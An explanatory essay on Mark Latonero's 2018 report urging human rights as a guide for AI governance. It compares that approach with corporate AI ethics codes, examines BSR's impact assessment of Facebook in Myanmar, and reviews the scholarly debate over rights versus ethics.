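# Mark Latonero's 2018 report on human rights and AI governance, and the debate over ethics principles

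## AI ethics codes and human rights law in 2018

Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York, published Mark Latonero's report *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Upholding Human Rights & Dignity* on 10 October 2018. Latonero proposed that the people who build and regulate artificial intelligence take international human rights as their guide, or "North Star". He wrote for technology companies and governments, and for human rights advocates, many of whom had yet to take much interest in AI.

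Latonero came to the subject from human rights work. The Carr Center, a human rights centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, listed him as research lead for data and human rights at Data & Society when it announced its 2019 technology cohort. His Data & Society biography, *Mark Latonero*, also lists a research professorship at the University of Southern California, where he led a project on technology and human trafficking, and a period as innovation consultant to the UN's human rights office. He later took posts in government.

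In 2018 most public discussion of how AI should behave used the language of ethics. Companies were publishing AI ethics principles, which are lists of values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation says will guide its AI work. Usually nobody outside the organisation enforces them. Microsoft and Google published two of the best-known sets that year.

### The Microsoft and Google codes

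Microsoft published its AI principles in a book, *The Future Computed* (2018), which was released digitally on the evening of 17 January, according to Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018). The book sets out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Brad Smith, then the company's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group, wrote the foreword.

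Microsoft explained what it meant by each heading. Fairness, for instance, meant that a system advising on loans or medical treatment should make the same recommendation for everyone with similar finances or symptoms. The company also warned that a hiring tool might learn from employment records that most software developers are male, and so favour men. Much of this is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves open who counts as similar to whom, which is usually what is in dispute when somebody complains of unfair treatment.

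Microsoft handled compliance itself. Its AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) Committee brought together senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and legal to set internal policy and help resolve ethical questions about products and customers. Microsoft described no way for outsiders to bring complaints to the committee. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the book. The closest reference is a remark, in the passage on inclusiveness, that more than 160 countries have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

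Smith and Shum wanted laws as well as ethical principles, though. Their book described the idea that principles and best practices would be enough as "unrealistic and even misguided", and they expected governments to legislate within two decades. They wanted people to agree on principles first, then work out good practice, then write laws. Their model was privacy. In 1973 a US government department drew up a set of principles called the Fair Information Practices. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, built on them in its privacy guidelines, which in turn influenced the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. This is a fair precedent for principles turning into binding rules, but it took 22 years to get from the first list to the directive, and by Microsoft's own account the United States legislated sector by sector and never adopted anything so comprehensive.

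Google followed with its own AI principles on 7 June 2018, after a controversy over its part in Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the principles were "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. Their seven objectives were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other six.

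Google then named four kinds of technology it would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google, unlike Microsoft, mentioned human rights, though only once, in the last item. The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting* reproduced the four exclusions in June 2018 and criticised Google for giving few specifics about how it would keep to them.

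Google's mention of human rights applies only to technologies whose *purpose* is contrary to them, and very few products have such a purpose. A scoring tool that turned out to disadvantage an ethnic minority would instead fall under the objective on bias, where Google promised only to "seek to avoid" unjust impacts and said that the line between fair and unfair bias "differs across cultures and societies". The exclusion for harmful technologies has a similar gap, since Google would go ahead with a risky product if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. ARTICLE 19's *Google*, a response from an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, objected generally that these commitments lacked definition.

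Google's principles named nobody outside the company to judge whether it had kept them. In December 2018, two months after Latonero's report, Google announced a formal review structure of three groups, with a "responsible innovation team" to make the first assessment of new projects. That team included human rights specialists, according to 9to5Google, but Google did not publicly name the groups' leaders or members. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced an outside council on 26 March 2019, but Google had ended it by 4 April.

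### Whom human rights law binds

International human rights law consists of the treaties and custom, and the rulings interpreting them, that oblige states to respect and protect individual rights. It grew out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The declaration is not a treaty, but two treaties of 1966 made its contents binding on the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, free expression and fair trial, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as work, health and education. Lawyers call the three texts together the International Bill of Rights, as do Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*. By 2018 the United States, home to Microsoft and Google, had ratified the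 first covenant but only signed the second.

Taken alone, a treaty's right to privacy is no clearer than the word "privacy" in Microsoft's list, but lawyers have since clarified what the treaty right means. A UN committee of independent experts monitors each covenant and issues General Comments, which Raso and colleagues describe as authoritative interpretations of the treaties. International and domestic courts also apply the provisions to particular cases, and later courts can draw on those rulings.

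This work has produced both definitions and a method for deciding hard cases. Most rights allow some limits, and judges use a proportionality test to decide whether a given limit is acceptable. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* lists the steps. If the police wanted to run facial recognition in a public square, a court would ask whether any law authorises this and whether it serves a legitimate aim, such as finding violent offenders. The court would also ask whether something less intrusive would be enough, and whether the benefit is in fair proportion to the intrusion on everybody who walks past. Two judges may well answer differently, but each has to give reasons at every step, and a higher court can overrule them. The Microsoft and Google codes contain no comparable method for applying "fairness".

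All of this concerns states. For companies the main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, sometimes called the Ruggie Principles after John Ruggie, who drafted them. They rest on three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses, including abuses by companies.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with the harm they do cause.
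- Victims should have access to an effective remedy, whether through the courts or through some other grievance procedure.

The second pillar includes a procedure called human rights due diligence. For as long as it operates, a company looks for the effects of its business on people's rights, acts on what it finds, and reports on what it did. One way to look for these effects is a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which measures the effects of a product or activity against specific internationally recognised rights. Latonero recommended that companies carry these out on their AI systems. The Guiding Principles also set criteria for remedy procedures, which should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable and transparent. The OpenGlobalRights article supports the rights approach but concedes that nobody yet knew what an effective remedy for harm from AI should look like.

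The main difficulty with the rights approach is enforcing it against companies. The treaties bind states, and the Guiding Principles are soft law, which carries authority but which no court can enforce as it would a treaty or a statute. If a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she cannot bring the bank before a UN human rights committee. She can only complain there about her own government for failing to protect her, and only if that government has agreed to let the committee hear such complaints. Otherwise she depends on domestic law. In most countries in 2018, a technology company that disregarded the Guiding Principles ran little more legal risk than one that disregarded its own ethics code.

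### The April workshop and the case for rights

Some months before his report, on 26 and 27 April 2018, Latonero and Melanie Penagos led a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society, with participants from technology companies, civil society, universities, governments and international organisations. According to Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018* (2018), the central question was whether the international human rights framework can "effectively inform, shape, and govern" the research, development and deployment of AI. Participants also discussed how human rights specialists and engineers could understand one another, how rights relate to ethics, how people might obtain legal redress, and why AI's harms fall hardest on vulnerable groups. The institute added that a report from the meeting, presumably Latonero's, came out that autumn.

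The sharpest statement of the case against the ethics codes came from two other researchers. On 14 May, van Veen and Cath (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on Data & Society's site, took up the workshop's theme. Christiaan van Veen worked on human rights at New York University's law school and Corinne Cath at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They made two objections. Values such as fairness and inclusiveness have no widely agreed meaning, so it is hard to tell when a company has fallen short of them. And even where a breach looks plain, there is no outside judge: who decides that an "ethics violation" has occurred, and what follows from it? They took Microsoft's book as typical and called its internal committee a weak alternative to the public, external scrutiny of the human rights system. (Data & Society published this while its own founder and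 president, danah boyd, was a principal researcher at Microsoft.)

The first objection holds up well, and Google's remark about bias differing between cultures, published three weeks later, illustrates it. The second is weaker. The UN committees and human rights courts that van Veen and Cath had in mind mostly judge states. They are external to Microsoft, but they mostly have no power to rule on what it does. Van Veen and Cath knew that companies would not simply submit to these bodies, and relied a good deal on publicity. They argued that human rights carry moral weight and that a reputation for violating them harms a company, so activists can use the language of rights to put pressure on it even where no court will hear the case. That may be true, but such pressure is a different kind of accountability from a court judgment, and a well-organised campaign about ethics might also achieve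 it.

Van Veen and Cath acknowledged that AI developers might find human rights norms too vague for a technical field and human rights courts too slow for a fast-moving one. They replied that these institutions respond faster than people think, but cited no ruling on AI to show it. UN bodies had produced a handful of reports, on topics including autonomous weapons and care robots for older people. Van Veen and Cath accepted that, without more attention from the UN, the charge that human rights offered AI little guidance was "a valid one". They also cited a 2017 study in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found no reference to the human rights framework in AI strategies from the White House, the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons.

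They also wrote that they did not mean to dismiss the ethical questions AI raises. They said people working on human rights had much to learn from those working on AI ethics, and that ethical guidelines were still needed alongside domestic legislation.

Other groups made related arguments within months of each other. The Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, opened for signature on 16 May and called for remedies for people harmed by such systems. In September, Raso and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center examined six uses of AI, from risk assessment in criminal justice to essay marking. They asked how the technology changed the effects that institutions already had on people's rights, and found that it affected privacy most. Andersen's *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report for the digital rights organisation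 Access Now, surveyed the rights that AI could interfere with and recommended data protection laws, separate safeguards for government and private use, and further research. These groups were closely connected. Access Now had helped draft the Toronto Declaration and had taken part in the April workshop, and Raso and colleagues thanked Latonero for helping them refine their method.

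## What the report argues, and how its main tool fared in Myanmar

Latonero made his case in four steps in the report's executive summary. *AI and Human Rights* (2018), a law blog post, reproduced that summary the day after the report came out.

1. Some AI systems are already violating people's fundamental rights and freedoms.
2. If AI is to benefit the common good, the people who design and deploy it must at the very least avoid harming fundamental human values.
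3. International human rights provide "a robust and global formulation of those values".
4. Developers and governments should therefore let human rights guide how they design and govern AI.

(Strictly speaking, it is the governments and companies using a system that violate rights or fail to respect them. Much of the later argument over Facebook is about which of them did.)

People who write ethics codes could accept most of this. Microsoft, for example, had itself warned that a hiring tool might learn to favour men. The argument depends most on the claim that human rights state basic values in a form that is both robust and global, because that is the only reason it gives to prefer the treaties to a company's own list. The claim is fairly strong for governments, which the treaties bind, and weaker for engineers. Latonero acknowledged that human rights were "not written as technical specifications",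 so somebody still had to work out, for instance, what the right to privacy requires of a recommendation algorithm.

Latonero's conclusion is also modest. Avoiding harm to basic values is a minimum, and he claimed only that human rights help with "an important class of risks and harms". He wrote that they "cannot address all the present and unforeseen concerns pertaining to AI", and he asked scholars to study how human rights law and ethics interact. That request suggests he did not want rights to replace ethics.

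### Five areas of rights, and the recommendations

Latonero linked recent controversies over AI to five areas of human rights: nondiscrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression. All five have a basis in the International Bill of Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and free expression, and guarantees equality before the law and equal protection without discrimination. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to take part in their country's government.

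Discrimination is probably the hardest of these to spot in an AI system. A lender's model that isn't given applicants' ethnicity can still reject one group more often than another, for instance because it relies on postcodes. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it or knowing about it.

Latonero also gave an example of how rights can help designers. If they anticipate how a system might harm people with disabilities, they can build one that protects and promotes those people's rights. For instance, a team designing a voice-operated ticket machine would ask early on how someone with a speech impairment would buy a ticket, and could add a keypad before installing the machines.

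His recommendations went to six groups:

- **Technology companies** should open channels to local civil society groups and researchers, particularly in places where human rights concerns are high. They should also carry out human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) throughout the life of their AI systems.
- **Researchers** should take part in these assessments and rethink the method for AI. They should draw on algorithmic impact assessments, a newer kind of review that concentrates on automated systems. Latonero also wanted toolkits for particular industries.
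- **Governments** should acknowledge their human rights obligations and write a duty to protect rights into national AI policies, guidelines and "possible regulations". They should also press for rights-respecting AI at the UN.
- **Lawyers, policy makers, social scientists and engineers** should work together to turn rights into business models, workflows and product designs.
- **Academics** should examine the value and limits of human rights law for AI, the trade-offs between one right and another, and the effects of AI on people's rights in practice.
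- **The UN** should keep investigating and publicising AI's effects on rights, and check whether its own procedures for monitoring and redress are adequate.

These proposals are mild. They include no regulator or penalties, and law comes up only as a possibility. The main instrument for companies is the HRIA, which was voluntary in 2018.

### How an impact assessment works

Mining and garment companies, among others, were using HRIAs long before technology companies did. The UN Guiding Principles don't prescribe an exact method for an HRIA. The best-known early example from the technology industry is BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) of Facebook in Myanmar. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) is a nonprofit with more than 250 member companies. Facebook commissioned and paid for the work and commented on it before publication, but BSR kept editorial control.

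BSR began with a list of rights drawn from the International Bill of Rights and from treaties on matters such as racial discrimination, children and labour. It then read Facebook's documents, interviewed Facebook staff, and consulted about 60 people in Myanmar, including activists and representatives of civil society groups, start-ups and the government. Its staff visited the country twice, once for meetings that Facebook ran and once independently.

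BSR then assessed how severe each harm was. Following the Guiding Principles, it considered how many people a harm could affect, how badly it would hurt them, and whether a remedy could put them back where they were. It treated incitement to violence as more severe than the mistaken removal of lawful posts. Mistaken removals could affect any of Facebook's roughly 20 million users in Myanmar, but the harm is usually limited and Facebook can restore the posts. Incitement threatens a smaller group, including minorities and activists, but it puts their lives at risk, and taking down a post afterwards does not undo an attack. BSR's published tables explain these judgments in words and give no scores, so readers can follow the reasoning but not recalculate the result.

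BSR also considered how likely each harm was over the next five years and how much power Facebook had to prevent it. Finally, it graded Facebook's own connection to the harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish three grades, which are easiest to see in the clothing trade:

- A brand **causes** harm if its own factory poisons a river with dye.
- It **contributes to** harm if it sets a supplier such short deadlines that the supplier forces its workers to do overtime.
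- It is **directly linked** to harm if the supplier, against the terms of the contract, uses child labour to sew the brand's shirts.

A company that caused or contributed to a harm has to stop doing so and help provide a remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has, but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

### The warnings before the assessment

In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021), Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, a human rights lawyer, asked whether HRIAs, which Latonero had earlier recommended, were fit for use on AI or would become "ethics washing", the use of ethical commitments to look responsible without changing conduct. Their main case was BSR's work in Myanmar, which they judged a failure. They drew partly on interviews that Latonero had conducted with civil society organisations there.

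About 1 percent of people in Myanmar had used the internet before the country began to open up after decades of military rule. By 2018 about a third were using it, and for most of them Facebook *was* the internet. Most phones came with the app installed. The Rohingya, a Muslim minority living mainly in Rakhine State, had long faced severe discrimination, and successive governments had denied them citizenship. In 2016 and 2017 the authorities carried out killings and mass rape in what they called "clearance operations", driving out more than 650,000 people. A UN fact-finding mission recommended in 2018 that the military face prosecution for genocide. It also described how officials, military figures and Buddhist monks had used Facebook to spread fabricated stories about the Rohingya.

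According to Latonero and Agarwal, civil society leaders travelled to Facebook's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to explain how people were using the platform to stir up violence. They compared the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. The founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, later said that "it couldn't have been presented to them more clearly". BSR traced such complaints back to 2012.

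Civil society groups then wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about messages that had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents. Latonero and Agarwal date this letter to April 2019 in their text, but their footnote gives the correct date, 5 April 2018. The letter therefore came the month before BSR started work. One person told BSR that Facebook took real action only after the letter attracted attention.

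BSR was already working on the Myanmar assessment in May 2018, and the UN mission published its report only in August. Latonero and Agarwal are therefore wrong to write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators had found genocide. BSR finished in September, so it had time to take the UN report into account.

### Two omissions and a disputed grade

Latonero and Agarwal accept that BSR followed a standard method and that Facebook published the result in full, but they object to two omissions. The first is the algorithm behind the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees on opening Facebook. Facebook ranked these posts by how likely they were to hold a user's attention and draw likes, comments and shares. This ranking helped Facebook sell advertising, but it can also make sensational falsehoods more prominent. The second omission is the history of the Rohingya's persecution,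 which Latonero and Agarwal think any HRIA in Myanmar should have started from.

They are right about the News Feed. BSR described it once as "algorithmically ranked" but never analysed what the ranking did. BSR knew that ranking mattered, since it noted that Facebook made misinformation less prominent in the feed and passed on suggestions for promoting peaceful content. It also recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spreads, though it was thinking of the connections between users rather than the ranking. Otherwise, BSR's assessment presents AI almost entirely as a way to find harmful posts sooner. Some of the people BSR consulted doubted that AI could do even this, because there was little Burmese text for training such systems.

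The criticism about the Rohingya is slightly overstated but basically fair. BSR named them twice in its analysis, once as a minority denied citizenship and once as a target of hostile posts described by the UN mission. Its profile of the country gives the population shares of five ethnic groups and mentions jade and gems, but leaves out the Rohingya. BSR referred readers to other organisations' reports for the human rights background. This avoided repetition, but BSR never worked through how the persecution of the Rohingya changed the risks of running the product.

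Latonero and Agarwal are less accurate about how BSR graded Facebook's involvement. They write that BSR found Facebook had not caused or contributed to *any* human rights harm in Myanmar, but BSR did find that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes posts in error. They are right about hate speech and incitement. BSR wrote that Facebook "does not cause or contribute to these risks via its own actions" and is only directly linked to them through what its users do. BSR gave the same grade for discrimination, privacy and harm to children.

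These gradings don't fit together well. Facebook is said to contribute when a moderator deletes a lawful post, because Facebook has acted, but to be only "directly linked" when a user calls for violence, because the user has acted. Yet Facebook's ranking determines who sees the user's post and how prominently. The second grading would be reasonable if Facebook only stored the post. If BSR had counted ranking as Facebook's own action, it would have struggled to justify stopping at "directly linked".

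It is still unclear how much the News Feed's ranking contributed in Myanmar. Latonero and Agarwal rely on general descriptions of the feed and cite no measurement of what it promoted there. BSR found that people also spread rumours through Messenger and secret groups, and that most users copied and pasted posts instead of using the share button. Facebook had the data to settle this, so an assessor with access to its staff has good reason to ask about it.

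Another argument for "contribution" does not depend on the algorithm. Latonero and Agarwal quote John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles. He wrote in November 2018 that a company may unintentionally get a serious case wrong once or twice, but that a persistent refusal to change "makes the attribution of 'contribution' inescapable". BSR's account of complaints going back to 2012 fits this description well. I think Ruggie's argument is the stronger of the two because it depends only on the record of what people told Facebook and what Facebook then did.

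BSR's defence is that its findings concentrated on future harms, though it noted that many of the same harms had already happened. Facebook was at last acting in the second half of 2018, so "directly linked" may be a defensible grade for the years to come, even if "contributed" is the right one for the years before. But BSR gave no grade for the period that mattered most to the Rohingya. Its focus on the future also complicates Latonero and Agarwal's description of the assessment as backward-looking, because although BSR arrived late, it spent most of its effort on what Facebook should do next.

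BSR also warned against overestimating Facebook's role, because under international law the state has the duty to protect human rights. One interviewee said, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." Latonero and Agarwal object that such reasoning shifts responsibility away from the company, which chose to bring its product into that context.

### What Facebook did with the findings

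Facebook published the assessment on 5 November 2018, and BSR announced it the same day in a short post, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). BSR had recommended, among other things, a company-wide human rights policy, stricter treatment of misinformation that could lead to violence, enforcement figures for Myanmar, and a plan for the country's 2020 elections. It also wanted Facebook to preserve evidence for international investigators.

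Facebook accepted the criticism. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, wrote on the company's behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. He presented this as BSR's conclusion, but BSR's assessment had put it more gently and attributed the view to many of the people it consulted and to Facebook itself.

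Facebook reported some changes. In August 2018 it had banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the commander-in-chief of the armed forces. It employed 60 Myanmar language experts to review posts and expected to have at least 100 by the end of the year. It also said it had found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter before anyone complained, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. Facebook (2018) added that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter and was preserving data for investigators. These figures show that Facebook was removing more posts without waiting for complaints, but they cover only the posts it caught, so they don't measure how much hate speech remained.

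In its later *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, Meta (formerly Facebook) credits BSR's recommendations with informing significant investments in moderation, policy and product development. Latonero and Agarwal argue, however, that none of the changes Facebook announced in 2018 involved re-examining its AI systems or business model. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, similarly said in Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* that the company could not recover without changing its business model.

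### Repairing the tool

Latonero and Agarwal still want companies to use HRIAs, but to start them earlier and examine the technology. Before entering a market, a company should record the state of human rights there, with help from local groups. This baseline would let it see what changes after its product arrives. In Myanmar, a baseline would have shown repressive laws and a persecuted minority, enough to mark the country as a "hot spot" where Facebook needed to rethink its product. Companies should repeat the assessment as the system develops, because engineers keep updating AI systems and the data behind them changes.

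Latonero and Agarwal also want computer scientists and social scientists to work on the assessments alongside human rights specialists, who may otherwise be unable to tell whether an algorithm contributed to a harm or to suggest changes to the algorithm. They also want developers to document their choices, including the data they used, so that assessors can check them.

Assessors checking for discrimination should look at combinations of characteristics. Latonero and Agarwal cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 tests of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems did worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, but they did worst on darker-skinned women. Checking sex or skin tone alone would have understated the errors for this group.

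If a company refuses to cooperate, civil society groups could carry out an assessment from outside, though they would have less access to the system. Latonero and Agarwal acknowledge that the techniques and funding for outside assessments still need work.

All of this would give a company better information, but a lack of information only partly explains Facebook's failure in Myanmar, since people had flown to California to inform the company. Latonero and Agarwal acknowledge that continuing assessments assume "adequate resources and political will" at the top of the company. They therefore suggest that governments may need to combine voluntary measures with mandatory ones, as France had begun to do with a 2017 law on corporate due diligence. This goes further than Latonero's 2018 recommendations, which mentioned regulation only as a possibility.

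BSR's assessment would probably have satisfied a law that merely required companies to commission an HRIA, since BSR consulted local people and applied the Guiding Principles, and its work was published in full. Latonero and Agarwal therefore ask legislators to be specific, for example about when companies must carry out assessments, and to take advice from people who know how to evaluate AI systems. They also want companies to have procedures for changing course quickly and for compensating or otherwise helping the people they have harmed.

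## The debate over principles and rights

Two of the fuller academic treatments of human rights and AI cite Latonero's 2018 report only in footnotes. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) lists it as one of six examples of writing that favours a human rights approach. *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019) cites it once in a list of civil society documents and once to support a sentence about human dignity, with the page number left blank in the preprint. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, added the report to its Just Tech website in November 2021 with a short description. Writers seem to have cited the report mainly to show that a rights approach existed, while others made the stronger arguments for it.

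Latonero returned to the subject in August 2020, in an essay for the Carr Center called "AI Principle Proliferation as a Crisis of Legitimacy". The title is much harsher on ethics principles than his 2018 summary, where he asked scholars to study how rights and ethics interact. Su cites an inventory that had already reached 167 statements on AI ethics and governance by April 2020.

### The case against ethics codes

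Saslow and Lorenz (2019), writing for a German think tank, made the bluntest attack, calling ethics "a fig leaf" in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*. Like van Veen and Cath the year before, they complained that ethics principles are vague and unenforced. They added that American and Chinese companies dominate the discussion, and that each new committee starts from scratch, so publishing more documents brings nobody closer to agreement.

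Saslow and Lorenz's best evidence for human rights as an alternative is the internet. When it created new threats to privacy and free expression, lawyers argued that existing treaties applied online as well as offline, rather than drafting a new set of rights. The UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution on human rights on the internet in 2012. This suggests that general rights can cover technology their drafters did not foresee, although Saslow and Lorenz admit that digital rights are not yet fully defined. They are less convincing when they cite *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, to show that human rights standards are enforceable, because the court based that ruling on the US Constitution and overturned it in 2022.

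Yeung and colleagues argued more carefully. They called AI ethics an "empty vessel" that any company could fill with the values it liked, and gave four reasons for filling it with human rights:

- Human rights supply an agreed minimum standard of conduct.
- They belong to a particular kind of political community, constitutional democracy, while most codes have no such grounding.
- Lawyers have a method for resolving conflicts between rights.
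- Courts and other institutions already exist to investigate complaints.

The appeal to democracy is slightly at odds with the claim that human rights are universal, because it gives an undemocratic government no reason to adopt them. The other three reasons are stronger, but they depend on how well a country's courts and institutions work.

Ethics codes could also do harm if they persuade governments that no law is needed. Ben Wagner named this practice "ethics washing", according to ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019). Yeung and colleagues quote Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, who called the codes a "genius move" by the industry because they delayed work on legislation.

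The charge of ethics washing is that codes do not change what companies do and that companies use them to hold off regulation. There is some decent evidence for the first claim. ARTICLE 19 points out that Facebook backed an AI ethics institute in Munich and helped found the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and other groups, yet researchers found that Facebook delivered advertisements in ways that discriminated by gender and race. ARTICLE 19 also cites a study in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and observed no effect.

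The claim about holding off regulation is mostly about motive, and the evidence is mixed. Microsoft called for legislation in its 2018 book, and Yeung and colleagues note that the company later called for regulation of facial recognition. They also quote Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher on AI ethics, who found similar requests from Google vague and superficial. Public statements don't settle the matter, because a company can sincerely want legislation in general and still oppose every particular bill.

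None of this shows that ethical values themselves are the problem. McNamara and colleagues would probably also have seen no effect if they had given the engineers the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The codes lack enforcement, which a legislature could provide for a fairness principle as easily as for a treaty right. Much of the argument for "rights over ethics" is therefore an argument for law over voluntary commitments.

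Yeung and colleagues accept that self-regulation has worked in a few industries, such as American nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear operators were a "community of shared fate", presumably because another accident at any plant would have threatened them all. AI companies have less reason to police each other, because they compete to reach the market first and a scandal at one may well win customers for another.

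Yeung and colleagues therefore want legislation. Developers of high-risk systems would have to consult the people affected, and redesign the system, or even the business model, if the risk to human rights was too great. They would also have to test their systems throughout development and use, and keep records that let others trace what a system had done. An independent regulator would investigate breaches and impose sanctions. Latonero had not proposed such a regulator in 2018, and Yeung and colleagues complain that civil society proposals in general gave "scant attention" to enforcement.

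### Writing rights into the codes

ARTICLE 19 agrees with most of this criticism but would rather improve ethics initiatives than abandon them. It credits them with bringing disciplines together and allowing discussion across national borders. It objects to ethics initiatives "in isolation", without precise duties or independent oversight.

ARTICLE 19 recommends that companies base their codes explicitly on human rights and identify who owes each duty and who holds the corresponding right. If a bank's code promises that its lending model will be "fair", for example, a rights-based version would commit the bank to treating each applicant without discrimination and would tell rejected applicants where to complain. ARTICLE 19 also wants civil society groups to join ethics initiatives and press for rights-based language.

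Civil society groups may find it difficult to take part in making AI policy. ARTICLE 19 reports that India set up an AI task force without any civil society members, and that the three expert advisers to the British government's AI office were a computer science professor and two people from industry. It also says that industry pressure led the European Commission's expert group to drop some "non-negotiable" principles from its guidelines.

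Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has tried something similar. Su describes its published human rights statements, which match the effects of AI to particular provisions of the UDHR and list steps to reduce the risks. She considers this a good example of corporate ethics and human rights reinforcing each other. The statements are more specific than most codes, but Cisco still decides for itself whether it has complied with them.

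The philosopher Luciano Floridi warns that non-binding AI instruments can create a false sense of security, because they look like governance and so reduce political pressure for regulation. His argument is about soft law in general, so it applies as much to a company's voluntary pledge to follow the UN Guiding Principles as to an ethics code.

### When rights conflict

Canca (2019), who founded the AI Ethics Lab, objected to the rights approach itself. In *AI & Global Governance*, she argued that the UDHR cannot replace ethics because it gives no guidance when rights conflict. She was answering Raso and colleagues at Harvard, not Latonero. She wrote that people agree on the UDHR only in general terms, and that at that level they also agree on ethics, since hardly anyone denies that health and justice matter.

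Canca's example is AI that diagnoses disease. An accurate system supports the right to life, but its developers need patients' data to build it, which limits the right to privacy. If engineers find a way to protect privacy completely, there is no conflict, and any sensible moral theory will approve. If they can't, and patients are dying in the meantime, Canca thinks anyone relying on the UDHR has reached "a dead end".

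She is nearly right about the text of the UDHR. Article 29 allows laws to limit rights in order to protect other people's rights or the general welfare, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against each other. But Yeung and colleagues also point to the European Convention on Human Rights, which 47 countries had ratified when they wrote. It allows a state to restrict free expression for listed purposes, such as protecting health or other people's rights, if the restriction passes the proportionality test. The convention's article on private life has much the same structure, so a court could apply the test to Canca's example.

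Suppose a public health service wants to give a company a million patients' scans and records to train a tool that detects cancer. A patient objects, and the case reaches a court, which takes four steps.

1. It asks whether a law authorises the transfer, in terms clear enough for patients to foresee it. If the service merely signed a contract with the company, it loses here, however good the tool is.
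2. It asks whether the transfer has a legitimate aim. Detecting cancer is one. Letting the company build advertising profiles from the same records would need a separate justification, which the service would struggle to find.
3. It asks whether something less intrusive would work. The service has to explain why the company needs patients' names, why 100,000 records would not be enough, and why the company cannot train the tool on the hospitals' own computers.
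4. It asks whether the benefit is in fair proportion to the intrusion that remains. This depends on matters such as how easily somebody could identify patients from the records, and whether patients can opt out.

The first three steps settle many questions, mostly through evidence about law and engineering. They would rule out handing over named records if anonymous ones worked as well. They can also expose restrictions that don't achieve their purpose. ARTICLE 19 describes how Facebook automatically removed posts in Myanmar that contained "kalar", a slur for Rohingya Muslims. This censored people discussing the slur, while those using it as an insult changed the spelling. Facebook could have learned this by checking whether the measure worked, without any theory about the relative value of speech and safety.

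The third step already requires some moral judgment. If training the tool on hospital computers made it slightly worse at finding tumours, someone would have to decide whether that was still an acceptable alternative.

The fourth step depends much more on moral judgment. Suppose the tool would save 300 lives a year, but asking every patient for consent would delay it by two years. The court then has to weigh about 600 deaths against the use of a million people's records without their consent. Judges can learn from earlier rulings which considerations count, and they can compare the case with similar ones. But the test has no rule for how many lives justify how much intrusion.

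The result may also depend on who sues. When a patient complains about privacy, the health service has to justify the intrusion. If a cancer patient sued over the service's failure to develop the tool, the service would cite privacy in its defence. Courts generally give governments more leeway over what they provide than over how they interfere with people, so the cancer patient would probably find it harder to win.

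Canca is therefore wrong about the dead end but right that somebody still has to reason morally. But her own methods leave the same problem. She suggests that a utilitarian would make the tool as efficient as possible while minimizing privacy violations, and concedes that people could still dispute where to draw the line, which is the question the court faces at the fourth step. A Kantian, on her account, would require consent, which might mean accepting the two-year delay. A court at least has the authority to choose between such answers.

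Part of the disagreement is about what "ethics" means. Canca defends ethics as a method of reasoning, which is compatible with Yeung and colleagues' attack on the lists of principles that companies publish, which rarely explain what to do when two principles conflict.

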